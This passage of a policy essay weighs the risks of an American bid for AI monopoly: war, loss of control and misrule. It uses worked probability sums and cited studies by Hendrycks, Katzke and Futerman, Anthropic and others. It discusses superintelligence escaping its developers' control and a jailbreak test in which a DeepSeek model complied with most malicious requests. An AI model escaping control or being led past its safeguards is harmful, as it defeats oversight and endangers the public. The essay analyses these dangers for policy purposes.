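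Hendrycks and colleagues report that Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

### Risks that would exist anyway

Even without a bid for monopoly, companies could lose control of the more powerful AI they are already building, and the United States and China could fight over Taiwan. The danger a bid adds is the total risk with a bid minus the risk that exists without one. Suppose that without a bid, the chance of war is 5 percent, the chance of losing control is 7 percent, and the chance that somebody gets a monopoly anyway is 5 percent, with an even chance of misrule if they do.

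| Danger | With a bid | Without a bid | Added by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Misrule | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Total | 21.7 | 10 | 11.7 |

The bid now adds 6 through war and loss of control and 5.7 through misrule, so the two kinds of danger are almost equal. The bid still more than doubles the total.

People who favour racing usually expect a much worse outcome if the United States holds back. If China would then have a 40 percent chance of getting a monopoly and a 90 percent chance of misusing it, the figure for misrule without an American bid is 21.6. That raises the total without a bid to 30.1 and makes bidding the safer choice. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what China would do, and China is not visibly making a bid.

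Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI and favour an international halt, compared an American national project with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rated each option's risks as low, medium or high.

| Option | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
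| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

They think a national project would carry higher risks of war and lasting bad rule than light regulation of private companies, which is closest to the present situation. But they also think it would make it harder for terrorists and other malicious people to get dangerous AI. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases. These ratings are too coarse to show whether a bid would make loss of control somewhat more likely, but they suggest that avoiding a bid would not by itself make AI safe.

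The difference between the dangers of AI and the dangers of hurrying is clearer in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear an extra expected cost c, which covers war, misuse and loss of control. Accelerating while the other country does not is worthwhile if

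(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would at the normal pace, but its expected payoff falls from 60 to 50. If c is 20, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as it expects the other not to.

The model assumes that acceleration by one country brings the full extra cost, that both countries agree on how large that cost is, and that acceleration improves a country's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues note that haste might instead cause accidents, and that a public backlash could then slow development.

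### Three barriers and a tree of outcomes

Katzke and Futerman think a state would have to get past three barriers in turn to win a race to superintelligence. It would have to avoid or survive a war with its rivals, keep control of the superintelligence, and then stop the people in charge of the superintelligence from taking over the state. They give no probabilities, but if a state had an 80 percent chance of getting past each barrier, it would have a 51 percent chance of getting past all three.

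They argue that the second barrier is highest when a monopoly is possible. To dominate everyone, a superintelligence would have to beat every plausible alliance of armed forces and other AI systems. That is likely only if AI improves extremely fast around that point, which would leave its developers very little time to find new ways to control it. Methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on one many times more capable. A system able to defeat every army would also do the most harm if it escaped.

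If they are right, the numbers in the sum cannot be changed independently. Someone who expects a very fast intelligence recursion to give the leader a monopoly should also expect a higher chance of losing control, and may not be justified in using the 2 percent figure that made the monopoly look worse than the bid.

The third barrier, misrule by the winner, is a danger of the monopoly rather than of the bid. One company, one project leader or part of the security services might control an American superintelligence. Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take time and public debate.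 A secret, hurried project would allow little of either, so it could make misrule more likely if it succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In their tree of possible outcomes, they consider extreme escalation the typical result and human extinction the worst. On one path, the project outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of a recursion, but never produces superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power barely changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. A bid could therefore risk war without producing a monopoly.

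Each obstacle the project must overcome makes the monopoly less likely, so the bid looks worse by comparison. Suppose the project has a 70 percent chance of staying ahead, then a 50 percent chance of escaping sabotage, a 60 percent chance of keeping control and a 60 percent chance of reaching superintelligence. Its overall chance of success is about 13 percent, and the figure for misrule in the sum falls from 7.2 to 2.3.

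The claim that extreme escalation is typical assumes that China would recognise the project as a bid for dominance and act on that belief. RAND's low estimate of the probability of preventive war is a reason to doubt that assumption. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that a recursion run at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, a danger that would remain even if China did nothing.

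### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and he sees this as a reason to be far ahead when it happens. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of the lead on making AI safe. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months would not.

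Aschenbrenner also had a plan for avoiding a last-minute attack. According to passages collected by Amadori and colleagues, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on building its own. He expected China to agree because it would have no better option. But the commitment problem would be at its worst then, because China would have to rely on a promise it would soon be unable to enforce.

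*2028* (2026), published by Dario Amodei's company Anthropic, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It proposes that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models and spreading American AI faster. It does not propose a monopoly, and it denies that the competition has a finish line. The main danger it describes is authoritarian rule, because dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work for them.

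Anthropic also argues that a close race would be bad for safety, because companies would release models sooner and governments would be afraid to regulate. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely to escape control.

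A wide lead would give the leader time for safety work, but the leader would have to choose to use it that way. Several competing companies share the American lead, so if one of them paused for six months to do safety work, another might overtake it, however far behind China was. The government could make them all pause, but Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

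A wider lead could also make an attack more likely, since a close race gives China less reason to attack. Suppose a long lead cuts the chance of losing control from 10 to 6 percent, which lowers the sum by 4 points. If it also raises the chance of war from 15 to 25 percent, the sum rises by 3 points, and the lead is still barely worth having. If the chance of war rises to 30 percent instead, the lead does more harm than good.

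Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gives more attention to misrule by democracies. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He warns about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. According to The Decoder, his main worry about autonomous weapons and AI strategists is that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

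These warnings support Katzke and Futerman's third barrier. A democratic government would probably be less likely than a dictatorship to misuse a monopoly, but the monopoly might weaken the institutions that made the government democratic. In the same essay, Amodei advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

### A monopoly that nobody planned

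A country could also get a monopoly without bidding for one. One company might discover how to automate AI research before its competitors did, or steady commercial growth might put a country too far ahead to catch. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans that found China's Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks, a gap like that could keep growing simply because Nvidia sells more chips.

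Katzke and Futerman doubt that a gradual lead would become decisive, because other countries would adopt the technology as it spread and rivals that saw themselves losing would have years to spy or intervene. But if rivals might intervene, ordinary commercial success could provoke the same attack as a deliberate bid.

A sudden discovery by a company would be less likely to lead to war, because rivals might not learn of it in time to attack, but it could raise the risks of lost control and misrule. The company might have no plan for controlling the AI it had built, and there might be no law on who could give the AI orders. A government therefore needs rules for a company that is about to gain a monopoly, even if the government never intends to seek one itself.

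### The case for speed

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In the RAND collection, she argues that crises escalate mainly because governments misread one another's abilities and intentions. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could reduce misunderstanding by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and that reaching it sooner would shorten the dangerous period.

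How much a shorter period of uncertainty helps depends on how haste changes the yearly risk of war. If that risk is 4 percent, the total risk over ten years is about 34 percent. If faster development cut the period to three years but doubled the yearly risk, the total would fall to about 22 percent. Over those three years, the yearly risk would have to more than roughly triple for the total to exceed 34 percent.

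Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that haste does raise the risk. He notes that AI companies sometimes held finished models back for many months in the past, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. His evidence concerns accidents and misuse more than war, but Kreps's calculation would have to include those risks too.

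Her own example, the Cuban missile crisis, also raises a doubt. It happened 17 years after the first atomic bomb, which suggests that the arrival of a new weapon does not quickly end uncertainty about how a rival will use it.

Kreps does not defend a bid for monopoly. She assumes that governments and companies can roughly judge their rivals' progress from published tests and computing power use, and she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A state that wanted a monopoly would have strong reason to hide its progress, which would increase the uncertainty. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Anthropic expects world-transforming AI by 2028. If that is right, the wait could not be shortened by much.

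### Peace under a single power

Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one supreme decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own position. This could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Bostrom argued that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers might never solve, including wars and arms races. He also recognised that if a singleton turned out badly, all of civilisation would suffer, since no one outside it could correct it.

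This argument has some force because a world with several great powers may be prone to war. Even a 0.5 percent chance of war each year amounts to about a 39 percent chance over a century. If the harm of such a war is 30, the figure used earlier, the expected harm is 11.8, compared with 4.5 for a war during the bid.

But only a successful bid would bring this peace. With a 40 percent chance of success, the bid would prevent 4.7 of the 11.8 on average. That is barely more than its own danger of war, which leaves almost nothing to offset the 10 for loss of control. Even if a multipolar world were certain to have one such war in the next century, the bid would prevent only 12, still less than the 14.5 it risks. The argument for a single power holds only if wars would be much worse or more frequent than this, or if there is a safer way to establish one. States might also reduce the yearly risk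 of war without a monopoly, for instance through better crisis communications. And if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AI, a monopolist could not fully impose peace.

A monopolist might also have to fight a war to keep its monopoly, and RAND's researchers think this is more likely than a war to prevent one. The harm from such wars counts as part of the danger of the monopoly. If the monopolist had a 2 percent chance each year of starting a war as harmful as the one in the first table, the chance of at least one such war in 50 years would be 64 percent. After adjusting for the 40 percent chance that the bid succeeds, this would add 7.6 to the 7.2 for misrule, for a total of 14.8, making the monopoly slightly more dangerous than the bid.

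Such wars might be short and one-sided, and so less harmful than a war between equals, though not for the country attacked. The need for them might also grow. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The monopolist would then have to police ordinary computers worldwide as well as a few large data centers, and this surveillance would give it more ways to abuse its power.
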